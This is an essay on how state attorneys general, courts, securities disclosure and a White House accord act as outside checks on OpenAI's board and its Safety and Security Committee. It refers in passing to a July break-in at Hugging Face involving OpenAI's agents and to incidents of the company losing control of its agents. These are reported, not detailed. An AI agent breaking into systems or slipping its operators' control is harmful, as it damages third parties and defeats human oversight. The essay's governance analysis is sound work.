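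A charity controls OpenAI, so its directors answer to state attorneys general, who have no comparable authority over any other leading developer. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) cites a state law that gives the attorney general "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts". Delaware's attorney general oversees charities incorporated there, and either official can go to court without owning shares.

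OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit as a minority stockholder that made grants for health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares that plan with the eventual restructuring and counts 20 concessions, including the Foundation's continued power to appoint the company's directors and its committee's power to halt a release. The nonprofit's stake also rose from a reported $30 billion, or 9–19% of the company, to 26%. OpenAI also had to adopt its old charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.

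The attorneys general did not get everything. The nonprofit lost its special right to govern AGI, and the mission outranks profit only on safety and security, so the company may weigh stockholders' interests in other decisions, such as lobbying. The Foundation will also get more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could tempt the Safety and Security Committee to favour speed.

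The two attorneys general had leverage before the restructuring because OpenAI wanted to restructure to raise money, and investors would have been wary while two states might sue to stop it. They lost much of that leverage once they agreed not to object. They kept the right to meet a committee of the Foundation's board twice a year and the company's senior executives at least every quarter. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights, and they may hire experts to study it at OpenAI's expense. They can also take the Foundation's directors to court for neglecting its purpose, for instance by allowing the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

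This last power comes closest to forcing a reluctant board to act. A Foundation director who would rather not overrule Sam Altman might do it to avoid having to explain his inaction to a judge. But the attorneys general would first have to learn that the committee had a reason to act, and the committee's written terms, which date from September 2024, are not public.

### Compliance after one year

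*OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by critics of the company, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The agreements gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who did not also sit on the company's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano several weeks before the deadline. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

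The company's side of the story comes mostly from testimony and from its spokesman, Drew Pusateri.

| Subject | Critics' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Separate directors | Two of 11, the bare minimum | Appointed Christiano before the deadline |
| Use of the committee's powers | Nobody outside knows when or why | The committee formally asked to delay models twice, and nobody pushed back |
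| The July break-in | OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided it | Has published detailed reports and strengthened safeguards |
| Staff for the committee | No public sign of any | No figures in public |

Not For Private Gain records that Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He added that the committee had often held up a model in practice by asking for more data before its final review. His testimony is the clearest public sign that a body above management has changed OpenAI's release schedule.

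How much the delays prove is unclear. Kolter said there had been no pushback, but managers may have agreed with the requests or known they would lose. A three-day delay for one more test would be a much smaller achievement than a three-month delay while a rival launched first. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the dates, the length of each delay and what the committee wanted changed. The annual public report on OpenAI's progress toward its mission, which the restructuring agreements require, would be a natural place for these details.

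Both the coalition and the report card find fault with the directors' independence. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Altman has more than $2 billion in personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the report card. It also lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. OpenAI may have had good commercial reasons for each of these deals, but the agreements let OpenAI's board decide which of its own members count as independent.

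The report card is a campaign document, so its claims need checking. For example, it says OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face break-in, but the OECD's summary dates the change to August, after the break-in. Its complaint about overlapping boards is easier to verify, and could be right even if OpenAI has broken no agreement.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. A ruling in his favour could have shown that a donor can hold a nonprofit's board to its purpose after the attorneys general have accepted a compromise.

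In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, because the three-year time limit had run out. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", and suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

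The decision is not an endorsement of OpenAI's restructuring, but it gives future donors a reason not to wait before suing. However, a charity can drift from its purpose for years before anyone outside can prove it, so a donor may not have enough evidence until it is too late to sue.

The trial was still useful to people who study boards because it produced testimony about Altman's dismissal and Kolter's account of the two delays, in more detail than OpenAI had published. Witnesses answer questions under oath that companies can ignore when journalists ask.

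### The lawsuits of November 2026

California sued OpenAI on November 16, which was 126 days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own policies and created a public nuisance by testing models it knew were dangerous. The state brought the case under laws that apply to any business in California, so it could bring a similar one against a developer that isn't controlled by a charity.

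Xinhua reports that the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents OpenAI is said to have admitted as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, about what OpenAI took in every 16 minutes in 2025. If the judge instead counted each misled customer as a violation, the penalties might reach billions of dollars. The court orders could matter more than penalties of either size, because a judge could require the committee to approve certain tests, and managers who ignored that requirement would be in contempt of court.

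Pusateri replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI takes misaligned behaviour seriously and will keep working with the attorney general. According to the complaint, though, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are allegations, and a company facing a lawsuit has reasons to be careful about what it hands over. But the attorney general already had a right to quarterly meetings with OpenAI's executives, which evidently did not give him what he needed.

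Suing the Foundation gives its directors a reason to take their job more seriously, but it also puts them on the same side of the case as the managers they oversee. Their lawyers may advise them to write down as little as possible about past failures just when the board most needs to discuss them frankly.

Four days before California's suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups rely on the same unfair competition law as the state, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the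 groups may be able to meet this requirement.

A judge may be reluctant to halt an industry under a law written for unfair business practices. But an order against all five companies would weaken the argument that if one company stops, its rivals will go ahead, though developers in China and elsewhere would be free to continue. The suit also quotes warnings by Dario Amodei and Musk about what AI could do. If such statements become evidence against the companies, their leaders may stop making them, and directors would lose one of the few frank assessments managers give in public.

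Other states have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Pusateri responded that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. But Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI announced it had restarted its largest training run on August 28. Pusateri may have meant different models or a later pause. Outsiders cannot easily tell which models a pause covers or when it began, and a judge would have to find out before writing an order that a company could not evade by renaming a project.

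### Disclosure before OpenAI's listing

OpenAI will again depend on a public authority when it lists its shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) asks the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses the risks in its governance. Bracy and co-author Orson Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations. One risk they cite is that the company's articles give the Foundation authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining them.

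The request is meant to serve investors, but it could also help a board. Directors who sign a prospectus can be personally liable to investors for false statements in it unless they made a reasonable investigation. A director who has to sign a prospectus that says how often OpenAI loses control of its agents will want to see the full record of incidents first. Managers find it harder to put off a director's request for that record than an ordinary question at a board meeting, because the listing cannot go ahead without the signatures.

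Investors might use the same disclosure to press for a narrow definition of safety, since a committee that can halt any release could reduce their returns. The commission may also require little disclosure from OpenAI. Bracy writes that it has proposed rules requiring less disclosure from more highly valued companies.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). The accord calls for controls on the most advanced models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding'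 Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for legislation later.

The companies agreed on dates in December, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The last column is an assessment of what each step could do for a board.

| Deadline | Commitment | Likely value to directors |
|---|---|---|
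| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Small, unless the team reports to them |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Large, if they choose the auditor and get the findings first |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Small |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Moderate, since they can measure managers against a written rule |
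| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Moderate, as a fixed occasion to ask questions |

The auditor could make the biggest difference or almost none, depending on who controls it and when it must finish. Since 2002, American law has required a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, to hire and oversee the firm that checks its accounts, because managers who choose their own auditor can choose a lenient one. The published commitments say only that each company will hire a safety auditor. If managers pick the firm, set its questions and edit its report, directors will still be relying on the people they are supposed to oversee. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline, so a company could comply fully on December 31 and release several models before the auditor had checked anything.

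The accord could make the most difference at the companies without a mission guardian. OpenAI and Anthropic already have directors who specialise in safety. At Meta and SpaceX, a committee that meets to review AI safety would at least give an independent director a set time to consider the subject, although Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk could still replace any member they found too strict. Nobody can sue if the committee never meets, because the companies have promised only to "aim" for such meetings.

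Even a weak promise can help a director who already wants to act, because it is easier to tell a popular chief executive "The White House expects this by January 31" than "I don't trust your tests." But it doesn't make an unwilling director do more than attend the meeting and approve the minutes.

### Weighing the help from outside

Outside enforcers don't depend on a company's employees and investors, as OpenAI's board did when it was defeated in 2023. An attorney general keeps his job even if 700 engineers resign, and he doesn't need investors' money. An order against a rich company may even be easier to get, because the company can obey it without going bankrupt. Growth also brings more of these enforcers, since a listed company has disclosure duties and thousands of stockholders, and a widely used product attracts officials who want to protect the public.

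Legal action is slow, however. California moved quickly by legal standards, but OpenAI had repaired its systems and resumed major training before the state filed. A trial could take years. If a model could do irreversible harm within a week, a lawsuit could only punish the company afterwards, and the expected penalty would have to be large to deter the company beforehand. Suppose a rushed release is worth $2 billion to a company and there is a 5% chance that a court will later penalise it. The penalty would have to exceed $40 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

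Officials also see less than directors do. Although the attorneys general had quarterly meetings and subpoenas, California says it still doesn't know the full number of incidents. A determined director could ask for the list at the next board meeting and have engineers explain it. Directors and officials are therefore more useful together. Directors can find out about problems while there is still time to stop them, and the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to ask and some protection when managers complain.

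Lobbying is a more serious worry as companies grow, because a company worth over $1 trillion can offer a state jobs and tax revenue, or threaten to move. The national government has so far preferred voluntary promises, although Swenson reports that this may change now that Democrats have won control of Congress. But there are many enforcers, and they differ politically, so winning over all of them would be much harder than winning over one board. A Democrat in California and a Republican in Florida have both sued OpenAI, and a coalition of state attorneys general told it to stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

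On the evidence so far, outside pressure works best when a company needs permission. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions when OpenAI wanted to restructure, but had trouble getting a list of incidents a year later. An official who wants stronger boards should ask for specific safeguards when a company needs permission, such as a safety auditor whom only the directors can dismiss, or a right for the committee to call the attorney general without telling management.

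California's case could provide the missing evidence if it reaches sworn testimony. Lawyers could ask when the Safety and Security Committee first heard about the agents, what it asked managers to do and whether they did it. If the committee learned in June and did nothing until officials began to investigate, the board acted only because of the threat of enforcement. If it had already demanded changes and managers had resisted, a court order supporting the committee would show whether the law can enforce its decisions. If the directors learned of the break-in from the news, neither the memorandum nor the fear of a lawsuit had yet got them the information they needed.
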